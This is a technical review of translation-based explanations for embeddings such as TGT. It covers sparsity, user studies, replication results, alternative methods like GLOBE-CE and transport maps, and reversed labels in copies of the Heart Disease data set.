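With k = 3, having no penalty (λ = 0) works best. With k = 1, λ = 0 does badly because the cut removes two genes that contributed to the change. A moderate penalty puts the whole change into one gene before the cut. A larger penalty also shrinks that change, so the group ends up further from its target.

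A score at a single k can hide an important difference between methods. Suppose method A has a correctness of 0.95 with ten features and 0.30 with two, while method B has 0.85 and 0.80. A looks better at k = 10, but B is the better choice for someone who wants to follow up only two genes. Combining correctness and length into one number doesn't solve this, because somebody has to decide how much correctness an extra gene is worth. Plumb and colleagues instead plot correctness and coverage against k, arguing that the acceptable complexity depends on the application and the person. If the curves drop sharply below some k, the method needs about that many features. A better search might need fewer, because keeping the largest entries of a longer solution doesn't always give the best short one.

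### Does a shorter explanation reuse the same features?

Because TGT learns a new set of translations for each k, the one-gene explanation could name a gene that is absent from the two-gene explanation. A reader would find that confusing. Plumb and colleagues check for it with a similarity score, where e₁ is the shorter explanation and e₂ the longer one:

similarity(e₁, e₂) = Σᵢ |e₁[i]| · 1[e₂[i] ≠ 0] / ||e₁||₁

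The score is the share of the total absolute change in e₁ that falls on features that e₂ also changes. For example, if e₁ = (3, 0, −1, 0) and e₂ = (2, 1, 0, 1), both change the first feature but only e₁ changes the third, so the score is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

The score ignores the direction of the changes in e₂. If e₂ were (−2, 1, 0, 1), the two explanations would change the first feature in opposite directions, and the similarity would still be 0.75. The score also needs to be compared with chance. If e₂ changed k₂ features picked at random, the expected similarity would be k₂/d, or 3/4 in this example. A score of 0.75 is therefore no evidence of agreement here, but it would be strong evidence if e₂ changed 250 of 13,166 genes, where the similarity expected by chance is about 0.02.

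DBM always has a similarity of 1 because its shorter explanations are truncated versions of the same vector, so they only use features that any longer explanation also uses. High similarity is therefore not evidence of a good explanation.

TGT can score low because the stronger penalty favours different features, or because two training runs reached different solutions, since TGT draws pairs of groups at random. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their score includes this variation between runs. One could estimate this variation by training twice with the same λ and k and computing the similarity between the two results.

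### Do people find shorter explanations clearer?

Papers on counterfactual explanations often assume that sparsity helps people understand. *FCx* (2026) minimises the number of changed features to make its explanations more interpretable, and *From Top-1 to Top-K* (2026) states that greater sparsity reduces the cognitive burden on users. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 100 methods and concluded that the preference for sparsity rested mostly on intuition, sometimes with a vague appeal to the limits of working memory. Only 7 of the 100 had been compared with another method in a user study. The few researchers who suggested a good number of features disagreed widely, proposing anything from 1–2 to 8–30.

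The first direct tests that Keane and colleagues found were by Förster and colleagues in 2020, who showed people explanations with different numbers of changes. Participants rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with one. This is evidence against "the shorter the better", but it doesn't show how long an explanation can get before it becomes a burden.

*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few studies of explanations for groups. Its 207 participants predicted whether a model would classify a person as earning over $50,000 a year. In a training phase of 40 cases, they saw the model's answer and an explanation after each prediction. They then predicted 40 new cases without help. In one condition, each person described in the training cases had a separate counterfactual. In another, five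 similar people shared the same target values, such as a 50-hour working week. A third condition added a hint that the person belonged to a group.

Average accuracy in the test phase was 0.816 with separate explanations, 0.839 with group explanations and 0.832 with the hint. The main analysis found no effect of explanation type (p = 0.84), but Warren and colleagues report a significant upward trend across the three conditions, in that order, and conclude that group explanations modestly improve accuracy. That seems generous, since accuracy was lower with the hint than without it. Accuracy also rose from 0.795 in training to 0.829 in the test, but every condition included both explanations and feedback, so the study can't show that the explanations caused the improvement.

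The study provides no evidence about sparsity, because every explanation changed exactly two features. Its explanations also differ from translations, because they set everyone's week to 50 hours rather than adding the same number of hours to each person's week.

### Ratings of length and detail

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, studied what makes people satisfied with an explanation. They used 206 people's ratings of 30 explanations, and 196 of those people passed the quality checks. Participants rated their overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, and those seven together accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. The strongest predictors were feasibility (whether someone could make the change) and trust (whether the change would have the promised effect).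 Some of the correlation may arise because people give explanations they like high ratings on every quality.

Complexity had only a weak linear relationship with satisfaction, and Domnich and colleagues suggest that extra detail need not make people less satisfied. However, their complexity scale ran from −2 (too simple) through 0 (ideal) to 2 (too complex), so a straight line could miss a strong relationship. If satisfaction were 6 at the ideal and 2 at both extremes, the line would be flat even though complexity fully determined satisfaction. The ratings do show this kind of pattern, with high satisfaction clustered around 0 and low satisfaction more common at the extremes. This fits the idea that people want a moderate amount of detail, but it doesn't show how many features that is, because participants rated how complex an explanation felt.

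Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of sparsity measures with human judgement in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*. They took 85 counterfactuals from three data sets, which covered mushroom toxicity, obesity levels and heart disease. Each of 167 people rated 12 counterfactuals on accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The researchers averaged these ratings into a quality score and compared it with seven automatic measures, including the number of changed features and the sum of absolute changes.

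Across all 85 explanations, six of the seven measures, including both measures of sparsity, had correlations with the quality score between -0.1 and 0.1. The seventh, a score for how much closer the changed point lies to its new class than to any other, had a correlation of 0.31. On average, models trained on the combined measures predicted the ratings of new explanations less accurately than guessing the mean.

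The results differed between data sets, which the overall figures don't show. For mushrooms, the count and the sum correlated negatively with several ratings, and Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, ratings tended to be higher when, for example, the explanation changed a larger share of the model's most important features, which they interpret as a preference for fuller explanations. They found no clear pattern for heart disease. With only 25 to 30 explanations per data set, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more.

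These preferences are also uncertain because 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no" on the questionnaire, and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale before computing correlations. If it wasn't reversed, the mushroom result would mean that people preferred more changes. The overall correlation is weak either way, which is enough to show that a low k can't replace asking people.

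These ratings all measure people's opinions, which can differ from their understanding. Domnich and colleagues cite one experiment in which counterfactuals helped people predict a model's decisions but did not reliably increase their trust, and another in which satisfaction and trust rose but people's predictions did not improve significantly.

### Is a list of 250 genes readable?

Plumb and colleagues describe a 250-gene explanation of the difference between two groups of bipolar cells as sparse enough to be "human interpretable", but they did not test this with people. The user studies described above all used far shorter explanations. The data sets of Liedeker and colleagues have at most 22 features in total. Warren and colleagues doubt that non-experts could easily understand another method's explanations, which often change more than 20 features.

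Reading a list of 250 genes at ten seconds per gene would take about 42 minutes, and a map with 18 groups has 153 pairs to explain. Reading only the 17 basis translations would not be enough, because explanations cut to 250 genes may no longer add up to the explanations for the other pairs.

A biologist might do better than these figures suggest. Keane and colleagues point out that the best length may change when people can group features into larger units. Someone who recognises 40 of the genes as parts of one cellular process can treat them as a single item, though they still add 40 to the count k. Experts may also want more detail than lay readers. Domnich and colleagues cite a survey in which doctors preferred the explanations with the most causes. In their own data, rating patterns differed with medical background and machine learning experience.

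The useful length of an explanation also depends on the task. To check a cell type by staining tissue, as Shekhar and colleagues did, a biologist needs a few genes that clearly mark that type. To work out what the cells do differently, they might want a much longer list of genes, sorted by function, with the direction and size of each change.

Language models offer a cheaper way to estimate human ratings. The same group's earlier *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) trained one to predict whether an explanation's average rating would be low, medium or high, and it was right for 81% of explanations outside its training data. Its predictions reflect the preferences of the people who supplied the ratings, who were mostly not biologists judging lists of genes, so they don't show what experts need.

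A better test would adapt the design of Warren and colleagues. Biologists would see explanations that use 5, 25 or 250 genes for the same pairs of groups, and a control group would see no explanations. All participants would then predict where the model places new cells and choose genes for staining, while the researchers recorded accuracy and time.

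## How faithful are sparse explanations in experiments?

Plumb and colleagues compared TGT with the difference between means (DBM) on four data sets. Three are small and widely used: Iris (four measurements per flower), Boston Housing (13 features per district) and Heart Disease (14 features per patient). The fourth is the table of retinal bipolar cells. They trained scvis to map each data set to two dimensions and picked out the groups by hand. They compared average correctness and coverage at different explanation lengths k, keeping only the k largest entries of DBM.

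TGT needed few features on the small data sets. One was nearly enough for Iris, and the scores held up with as few as 5 features for Boston Housing and 3 for Heart Disease. On the cell data, TGT needed about 250 of the 13,166 genes, and DBM did clearly worse when limited to the same number.

Plumb and colleagues examine the change from cell Group 3 to Group 17. With 250 genes, TGT's translation fits Group 17 on the map much better than DBM's does. A small example shows how two explanations with the same number of genes can differ this much. Suppose a linear model gives gene X a weight of 0.1 and gene Y a weight of 3, and two groups differ by 5 in X and by 1 in Y. The groups are 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 apart on the map. If DBM is limited to one gene, it keeps X because X differs more between the groups, and this moves one group toward the other by only 0.5. Changing only Y, by about 1.17, would close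 the whole gap.

DBM is a fairly weak baseline, though, because it ignores the model. A stronger baseline would multiply each difference by the model's sensitivity to that gene, keep the genes with the largest products, and scale the result until it reaches the target. In the example, this picks Y and changes it by 1.17 without any search. The comparison with DBM therefore shows that using the model to choose genes helps, but only a comparison with a baseline like this one could show how much of the gain depends on TGT's optimisation.

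### On a linear map, two features are always enough

It is tempting to read the value of k at which the scores drop as a fact about the data, as if districts of Boston differed in about five ways. For a linear map this reading is wrong. If r(x) = Ax, then

r(x + δ) = r(x) + Aδ

so δ moves every point on the map by the same amount, Aδ, and correctness and coverage depend on δ only through Aδ. On a two-dimensional map, any two features that push points in different directions can be combined to produce any Aδ. For every translation that changes all the features, there is therefore one that changes only two and has exactly the same scores. The same two features can serve for every pair of groups, so the explanations can also be symmetric and transitive.

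For example, suppose that raising three features by one unit moves a point by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) respectively. The translation (1, 2, 1) then moves a group by (2, 3). The translations (2, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 2) move it by the same amount but change only two features each. But cutting (1, 2, 1) down to two features can leave (1, 2, 0), which moves the group by only (1, 2).

Something like this seems to have happened when Reijnaers and colleagues ran TGT on a PCA map of Boston Housing. Average correctness was 0.99 with all 13 features and 0.908 with five. Because PCA is linear, a two-feature translation that scores 0.99 must exist, but TGT did not find it. The drop at k = 5 therefore came from the search or from the cut after training, rather than from sparsity itself.

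This also limits what a short explanation can tell a biologist. Two groups of cells might differ in thousands of genes, yet on a linear map, changing two genes would still account perfectly for the difference in their positions. Those changes could be enormous, because the scores don't penalise size.

A neural network like scvis is not linear. The effect of raising a gene's expression may level off or change direction, so an explanation of the network may need more than two genes. But 250 is only the number of genes at which TGT works well on the cells, and a better search might need fewer.

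### Running the experiments again

Reijnaers and colleagues checked Plumb and colleagues' results in three ways. They updated the original code and ran it with the published trained models, which gave identical results. They retrained the models with the same code and got very similar results. Then they wrote their own implementation, with k-means in place of hand-drawn groups, and got similar or better scores on Boston Housing, Iris and Heart Disease. They lacked the computing power to run this implementation on the bipolar cells, so their check of the most interesting data set relies on the original code.

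The clearest discrepancy was on Iris, where average coverage fell from 0.833 to 0.66 after retraining. Reijnaers and colleagues attributed the fall to the groups. The retrained network arranged the flowers a little differently, and the hand-drawn groups changed with the arrangement, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Retraining the network while keeping the same flowers in each group would have separated them. In the rewritten version, with k-means groups and all four features allowed, coverage on Iris was 0.94. Some of that improvement may come from k-means, which tends to produce compact groups of similar width that suit translations.

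Hand-drawn groups make scores hard to compare between papers, because two analysts who draw different outlines on the same map are testing different explanations.

### Seven embedding methods and six data sets

Reijnaers and colleagues then extended the original experiments with three more data sets, on wheat seeds, wine and glass, and six more embedding methods. Three of the methods are linear (PCA, sparse PCA and truncated SVD) and three are nonlinear (kernel PCA, Isomap and locally linear embedding, or LLE). Isomap is designed to preserve distances measured along the data, like the distance between two towns by road.

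The table gives average correctness and coverage for four of the seven methods.

| Embedding | Housing | Iris | Heart | Seeds | Wine | Glass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder (scvis design) | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.33 / 0.33 |
| PCA | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.82 / 0.82 |
| Isomap | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.61 |
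| LLE | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.51 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.33 / 0.45 |
| Number of groups | 6 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

These scores are for the largest k that Reijnaers and colleagues tried, which was all or nearly all of the features. They therefore show whether TGT found any translation that works, but they are weak evidence about sparse translations.

Reijnaers and colleagues conclude that highly nonlinear embeddings are harder to explain with translations. Boston Housing and Heart Disease support this strongly, since PCA scores at least 0.99 on both and Isomap no more than 0.22. On Seeds, however, Isomap and LLE do almost as well as PCA. The autoencoder's low scores are a more serious problem for TGT, because Plumb and colleagues used this kind of model throughout. It scored between 0.33 and 0.40 on the three new data sets, although PCA scored 0.95 on Seeds and 0.82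 on Glass. Kernel PCA scored between 0.82 and 0.99 on the three original data sets, but Reijnaers and colleagues chose its kernel because it gave the best scores, and it did not work at all on the new data sets.

The low scores probably overstate how correct the explanations are between different groups. The tables of correctness include each group's comparison with itself, which is close to 1 by design. If the averages include these entries, a method that fails on every real pair would still score about 1 divided by the number of groups. The worst results are just above that minimum, at 0.16 for Heart Disease (minimum 0.125) and 0.37 for Wine (minimum 0.33). If so, the autoencoder's 0.39 on Wine would mean an average of about 0.09 between different groups, and Isomap's 0.22 on Boston Housing would mean about 0.06. The fall in Iris coverage would also be steeper, from about 0.75 to about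 0.49, if the original code averages in the same way.

The Wine results are the strangest in the table. Every method scored between 0.37 and 0.52, including the three linear ones, so curvature can't be the whole explanation. The Wine groups lie side by side nearly in a straight line, so on a linear map DBM, which lines up the averages exactly, should put most points within the tolerance. TGT apparently never managed this. For one pair of Wine groups on the Isomap map, correctness and coverage were both 0 and the learned changes were no larger than about 0.2 in any feature. Reijnaers and colleagues take this pair as a sign that no translation can suffice, but an optimiser stuck near its starting point would produce the same result. DBM scores on the same maps would have been the most useful row to add, because they would have distinguished the two explanations and taken only a few seconds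 to compute.

### Why curved embeddings defeat translations

There is also a real geometric obstacle, which Reijnaers and colleagues describe in terms of lines that curl up in a larger space. Suppose each item has two features and the data lie on a circle of radius 10 around the origin. The embedding unrolls the circle into a straight line, so that a point's position is its distance along the circumference. Group A sits at the right-hand side of the circle and group B at the top:

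- A = (10, −1), (10, 0), (10, 1), with positions of about −1, 0 and 1
- B = (1, 10), (0, 10), (−1, 10), with positions of about 14.7, 15.7 and 16.7

(The outer points lie very slightly off the circle, which makes no difference here.)

Translation between the groups is imperfect, even though they look like copies of each other on the map. DBM gives δ = (−10, 10), which moves the points of A to (0, 9), (0, 10) and (0, 11). These are all directly above the origin, so they all land at 15.7. With a tolerance of 0.25, correctness is 3/3 and coverage is 1/3. The reverse translation has the same scores. This differs from the pattern for groups of unequal spread, where low coverage in one direction goes with low correctness in the other.

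A runs vertically in the original features, while B runs horizontally. A translation alone can't align them because it preserves a group's orientation, and aligning them also requires a 90-degree turn.

A penalty on the size of the change can make this worse. The translation (−10, 0.5) has a penalty of 10.5 instead of 20, and it moves the average of A to (0, 0.5), which the model maps to 15.7, exactly B's average, so TGT's loss would be lower for this translation. But it moves the member at (10, −1) to (0, −0.5), below the origin, which the model maps to −15.7, on the far side of the circle. The loss doesn't reflect this error because it measures only the group average.

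Isomap and LLE add a further difficulty because they place a new point using its nearest neighbours in the training data. If a translation pushes a point off the curve, those neighbours may lie on a different part of the curve. For one pair of Iris groups on the LLE map, TGT's explanation changed every feature by roughly 0.1, and correctness and coverage were both 0.

### Letting the change stretch the group

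Since both unequal spread and curvature defeat a fixed shift, an obvious response is to allow more kinds of change. Reijnaers and colleagues suggest

x′ = Mx + δ

where M is a table of weights. If M is diagonal, it multiplies each feature by its own factor. This deals with unequal spread. The earlier group {0.9, 1, 1.1} becomes {10, 12, 14} exactly under x′ = 20x − 8.

A diagonal M can't rotate the group on the circle, because rotation requires the features to exchange values. The correct change replaces the first feature with minus the second and the second with the first. For genes, this would mean giving a cell as much of gene 2 as it now has of gene 1, which is precise but explains little. Reijnaers and colleagues leave rotations out for this reason. They think the diagonal version might work, but they don't report testing it.

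Scaling also has drawbacks. Each feature now needs two numbers, and a reader can no longer get the reverse explanation by flipping signs. The reverse of "multiply by 20 and subtract 8" is "multiply by 0.05 and add 0.4". Explanations along a chain of groups also have to be applied in order rather than summed, so TGT's scheme of adding and subtracting basis vectors would need replacing.

*GLOBE-CE* instead uses one shared direction δ and a separate scale k for each point, so that x moves to x + kδ. (This k is not the number of features.) The method explains classifiers and aims to move points across the decision boundary, for instance from loan rejection to acceptance. Suppose three rejected applicants are 1, 2 and 9 units from the boundary. A fixed translation that works for all three must move each by 9 units, while separate scales let them move by 1, 2 and 9, an average of 4.

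To find δ, the algorithm draws random directions at a fixed cost, keeps the one that changes the most predictions, and then tries up to 1,000 scales for every input. The tests mainly compare it with AReS, a rule-based method. On German credit data with a neural network, a single scaled direction changed the prediction for 85% of the inputs in about two seconds, while AReS changed 73% in 45 minutes. The worst result for a single direction was 58%, on a larger credit data set with a tree-based model, and using three directions raised it to 80%. Users also seem able to interpret scaled directions. In a study, 16 machine-learning practitioners were asked whether each of two models made it harder for one subgroup to change its outcome. Of the 8 who saw scaled directions, 7 described the bias correctly for the first model and 4 for the second. None of the 8 who saw rules did so for either model.

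These percentages aren't comparable with TGT's. *GLOBE-CE* defines coverage as the share of inputs whose predicted class changes, so an input counts even if it goes far past the decision boundary. In an embedding, the point has to stop among the members of the target group. The paper also criticises Plumb and colleagues for aiming at the training data instead of the model's decision boundary. That criticism is fair when explaining a classifier, but an embedding has no decision boundary, and the target region is wherever the target group's points lie.

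In an embedding, giving each point its own distance would help with some of the earlier failures. Under a linear map, each point would move in the direction Aδ, so a group could stretch or shrink in that direction but not widen across it. An explanation for 5,000 cells would include 5,000 distances as well as δ. *GLOBE-CE* summarises them as a distribution, which is readable but doesn't show how far each cell moves.

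### Transport maps and the percentage explained

The same choice between simple and flexible changes comes up in work on distribution shift, where the data a system receives come to differ from the data its builders collected. In *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, Kulinski and Inouye (2023) explain such a shift with a transport map, a rule T that moves each source point so that together the moved points resemble the target data. A translation is one such map.

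They start from optimal transport, which pairs source points with target points so that the total distance moved is as small as possible. An unrestricted map can be arbitrarily complex, so they propose two simpler families. A k-sparse map changes at most k features. A k-cluster map divides the points into k clusters and shifts each cluster by its own vector.

To judge a map, they use a measure called PercentExplained:

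PE = 1 − W²(T(source), target) / W²(source, target)

Here W² is the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one data set into the other. PE is 0 when T moves nothing and 1 when the moved points match the target exactly. It is analogous to R² in regression and doesn't require choosing a tolerance.

For the groups {0.9, 1, 1.1} and {10, 12, 14}, the points must move 9.1, 11 and 12.9, so W² starts at 123.4. After the translation by 11, the remaining distances are 1.9, 0 and 1.9, and W² is 2.4. PE is therefore 98%, although the translation's coverage is only 1/3. When two groups are far apart, most of W² comes from the distance between their averages, so any translation that lines up the averages has a PE near 100%. In that situation PE detects wrong shapes poorly, and coverage detects them better.

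The simplest k-sparse map in the paper takes the k features whose averages differ most and shifts each by that difference, which is DBM cut to k entries. Kulinski and Inouye prove that, once those features are chosen, no other translation of them gets closer on average to where optimal transport sends the points. This doesn't contradict TGT's advantage on the cells, because Kulinski and Inouye measure the fit in the original features, where DBM is the best translation, while Plumb and colleagues measure it in the learned embedding, where the model's weights matter.

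The k-sparse map is more flexible than the sparse translation because it moves each point by its own amount along the chosen features, following optimal transport. Both were tested on CivilComments, a collection of online comments with about 30,000 words as features. With ten words, the sparse translation explains 2.8% of the shift from comments about women to comments about men, and the k-sparse map explains 16.8%. For the shift from non-toxic comments about women to toxic ones, the figures are 0.3% and 10.5%.

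The flexible map explains much more of the shift than the translation, but the explanation given to the reader is almost the same. Both explanations begin with "add *man*", which accounts for 2.4% of the shift under the translation and 6.9% under the flexible map. The translation adds the word equally to every comment, while the flexible map adjusts the change for each comment based on its other words. The printed list omits these adjustments, so someone who applied its ten words uniformly would score much lower than the flexible map's 16.8%. Even the flexible map leaves more than 80% of the shift unexplained.

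A k-cluster map is easier to read because each cluster's translation can be printed in full. Kulinski and Inouye use one to compare men and women in 1994 US census data, with age, education and income as features. Based on the difference between means, women have a 20% lower chance of earning more than $50,000. With four clusters, the largest gap is among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where nearly 100% of men and 38% of women earn more than that amount.

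That finding is more useful than the average, though the method may cause some of the drop. Income is one of the three features used to form the clusters, so a cluster in which almost every man is a high earner was partly selected for high-earning men. Fewer high-earning women are available to pair with them, so the share of high earners has to fall. Comparing men and women of the same age and education, with income left out of the clustering, would give a cleaner estimate.

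### Why a flexible enough map can't fail

The scores improve each time the change becomes more flexible, and the logical end point is a map that sends every member of the starting group to a member of the target group. If the groups are the same size, one can write the pairs down in any order:

T(x₁) = y₁, T(x₂) = y₂, and so on

Each changed point is now an actual member of the target group. Correctness, coverage and PE are all 100%.

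This map explains nothing, and its score isn't evidence about the data or the embedding model, because neither could lower it. The map would score just as well for two groups drawn at random, or for a group of cells and a group of noise vectors. It is also perfectly faithful to every model, including untrained ones, because any r places yᵢ where yᵢ lies.

The map provides no compression. For 1,000 cells and 13,166 genes it contains about 13 million numbers, while a 250-gene translation contains 250. It also gives no output for a cell that isn't on the list. A translation's good score on a thousand cells is meaningful because the same 250 numbers have to fit all of them. Scoring on held-out points is therefore far more important for flexible maps than for translations, and reports on flexible maps should give the total count of free numbers along with the number of features.

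The newer method of Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, makes the sliding scale explicit. It explains differentiable classifiers, and it writes all the changed points at once as

X′ = X + K S D

The rows of D are shift vectors, S assigns each point to one of them, and K holds each point's distance. With one row in D, the formula gives the scaled direction of *GLOBE-CE*, or an ordinary translation if all the distances are equal. With as many rows as points, it gives a separate explanation for every point and is as flexible as the list of pairs. Between these extremes, the method learns the groups and their shift vectors together. It starts with one vector per point, and a penalty encourages the points to share fewer vectors. Another penalty keeps changed points out of regions where the target class has little data. None of the penalties counts features, so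 "sparse" here means few vectors, and each vector may still change every feature.

The published comparison also shows how much the results depend on the search for a direction. Furman and colleagues report the share of changed points that the classifier assigns to the desired class when the whole data set has to share one direction. On Blobs, an easy data set of separate clusters, *GLOBE-CE* scored 0.99 and their own method 1.00. On Digits, *GLOBE-CE* scored 0.00, a third method called GLANCE scored 0.30, and theirs again scored 1.00. Their global version and *GLOBE-CE* use the same form of change, one direction with a distance for each point, so a direction that works for Digits evidently exists. *GLOBE-CE* samples directions at random and probably missed it, because a random direction is unlikely to be a good one when there are many features. On Blobs, their method made larger changes,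 averaging 0.48 against 0.25 for *GLOBE-CE*, partly because it also tries to keep the changed points realistic.

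## Does the explanation recover structure known in advance?

Correctness and coverage test a translation only against the model, so a translation can move cells to exactly the right place on the map and still be wrong about the cells. Testing it against the data requires a case where the answer is already known. Plumb and colleagues used three sources of known answers: the labels that came with their data sets, an artificial data set, and changes they planted in real data. Later work on cells also uses biological knowledge from outside the data.

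### Agreement with labels

The three small data sets come with labels that the embedding model did not use, which give the species of each flower, the price of housing in each district and the diagnosis of each patient. Plumb and colleagues compared their groups with these labels and asked whether TGT's explanations made sense.

On Iris, the groups match the species closely. A small decision tree trained to predict the species relies mostly on petal width, and so do TGT's one-feature explanations from Group 0 to each of the other two groups. A method that picked one of the four features at random each time would have a 1 in 16 chance of naming petal width both times, so this is mild evidence in TGT's favour. It isn't stronger because petal length and petal width rise together in these flowers, so an explanation that named petal length could have been just as good and still failed the test.

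The Boston Housing comparison is looser. Between Group 0 and Group 2, where prices rise a lot, TGT increases the share of land zoned for large lots and reduces the tax rate and access to radial highways. Plumb and colleagues interpret this as a move from the city to the suburbs. Between Groups 3 and 5, which have similar prices, the main change is a move onto the Charles River. Both explanations also change a feature called B, which relates to a town's racial demographics. Its definition is unusual, and Plumb and colleagues note that interpreting a change in it would require a measurement the data set lacks.

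These readings are plausible, but it is hard to say what result would have counted as a failure. Of the 15 pairs of groups, Plumb and colleagues discuss the two whose prices stood out, and they interpreted the explanations after seeing them. If TGT had raised the tax rate instead, someone could have explained that too, by saying that expensive districts pay higher taxes for better services.

### The Heart Disease labels were almost certainly reversed

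The Heart Disease comparison shows that a plausible reading can prove little. Plumb and colleagues report the number of people with and without heart disease in each group, and the columns sum to 138 without and 164 with. Aha's original documentation, *Heart Disease Databases* (1988), gives nearly the reverse, with 164 without and 139 with.

A popular copy of the file on Kaggle has its outcome labels reversed. Burleigh (2020) noticed this when many of the expected risk factors for heart disease seemed to protect against it, and found that other users had reached the same conclusion. Pattabhi (2026), in *Typical Angina, Reversed*, matched the rows of two Kaggle copies to the original records and confirmed the reversal in both.

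| File | "No disease" | "Disease" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Cleveland data (Aha) | 164 | 139 | 303 |
| Kaggle copy as downloaded (Burleigh) | 138 | 165 | 303 |
| Groups of Plumb and colleagues, summed | 138 | 164 | 302 |

The difference of one person between the last two rows also has a likely explanation. Mohiuddin, Hossain and Sayeed (2026), in *A comparative performance analysis of ensemble learning and regularized neural networks*, used a file with the same counts as the Kaggle copy and found one pair of identical rows in it. The original has only 164 healthy people, so if the 165 are really the healthy ones, the repeated row must be among them. Removing it leaves 164 and 138, which are exactly the totals of Plumb and colleagues. (Mohiuddin and colleagues themselves treat the 165 as the people with heart disease, so the error is still in circulation.)

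This remains an inference from the counts, because Plumb and colleagues credit the UCI repository, which hosts the original, and don't mention Kaggle. The inference is strong, though, since leaving any one person out of the original gives 163 or 164 people without disease, not 138.

The correction reverses the risk of the groups that Plumb and colleagues discuss.

| Group | Share with disease, as published | Share with disease, corrected |
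| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ("balanced") | 57% | 43% |
| 3 ("low risk") | 21% | 79% |
| 6 ("high risk") | 88% | 12% |

TGT's explanation of the change from Group 1 to Group 3 was a moderate decrease in chest pain together with exercise-induced angina (chest pain brought on by exertion). Plumb and colleagues thought Group 3 was low risk, so they concluded that exercise-induced angina, rather than heart disease, explained these people's symptoms. With the labels corrected, Group 3 is high risk, and that interpretation is unnecessary. Burleigh found that exercise-induced angina was more common among people with heart disease.

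Even the "decrease in chest pain" probably means the opposite of what it seems to. Chest pain type is a category stored as a number, and Pattabhi shows that the original documentation lists the categories backwards. In the recoded Kaggle copies, 0 stands for typical angina, the type most strongly associated with heart disease, and 3 stands for no chest pain. If Plumb and colleagues used one of these copies, the decrease is a shift towards typical angina.

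The other explanation was that Group 1 consists of men and Group 6 of women. Plumb and colleagues found this consistent with Group 6 being high risk, because heart disease is the leading cause of death among women. That fact doesn't show that women are at higher risk than men, and in these data the people with heart disease are more often men. The corrected labels make Group 6 low risk, which is consistent with the group consisting of women.

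TGT never saw the labels, so none of this counts against it, and its explanations fit the corrected labels better than the reversed ones. But knowledgeable readers found the explanations convincing with the labels reversed, so their approval was weak evidence that the explanations were right.

Other researchers have made similar mistakes with the same data. Pattabhi sampled papers that applied SHAP, a method for dividing a prediction among the input features, and could read 124 of them. Of these, 32 stated whether a named type of chest pain raised or lowered the risk, and 25 of those got it wrong. The backwards documentation explains 22 of the 25 errors, and in nine of those 22 papers the researchers gave a medical reason for the false result. None of the 124 papers identified the reversal.

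Such comparisons would be more demanding if the real explanations were mixed with sign-flipped copies and experts had to pick out the real ones without first seeing TGT's output. One could also use data where everyone knows what to expect. *ACE* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) applied its explanation method to handwritten digits. To turn an 8 into a 3, the method disconnected the strokes at the top left and bottom left, as anyone would have predicted. It would be hard to invent an equally plausible explanation for removing the strokes on the right.

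### An artificial data set with a known cause

With artificial data, the experimenter knows how each feature arose. Plumb and colleagues generated 400 points for the four-feature data set on which they also tried Integrated Gradients:

- x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, plus noise from N(0, 0.2)
- x₃ is noise from N(0, 0.5)
- x₄ is x₁ plus noise from N(0, 0.05)

The first two features create four groups, and x₄ is an effect of x₁. Plumb and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to place the points in two dimensions. They then used both methods to compute the translations from Group 0 to the other groups.

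| Translation | Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 → 1 | TGT | −1.09 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0 → 1 | DBM | −1.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −1.03 |
| 0 → 2 | TGT | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 → 2 | DBM | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| 0 → 3 | TGT | −0.99 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 → 3 | DBM | −1.02 | 1.03 | −0.01 | −1.03 |

The two methods did equally well on correctness and coverage, but TGT left out x₄ while DBM changed it by −1.03 whenever it changed x₁. Plumb and colleagues conclude that only TGT correctly identifies the causal structure.

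The experiment shows that TGT can drop a redundant feature without losing accuracy. It doesn't show that TGT can distinguish a cause from an effect, because TGT's loss depends only on the group averages and on how the model responds to each feature. If the model had responded more strongly to x₄ than to x₁, TGT would have kept x₄ and dropped x₁, the cause.

PCA would produce such a model from these data. If 0.2 and 0.05 are standard deviations, the variance of x₁ is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. The variance of x₄ is slightly larger, 0.2925, because x₄ is x₁ with extra noise. In a large sample, the first principal component therefore gives x₁ a weight of 0.706 and x₄ a weight of 0.709, and the second component is x₂. Two groups that differ by 1 in both x₁ and x₄ lie 1.415 apart on the first axis. The smallest total change that closes this gap is to x₄ alone, by 1.415 / 0.709, or about 2. On a PCA map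 of the same data, TGT's best sparse explanation would therefore include only x₄ and omit x₁, which causes it.

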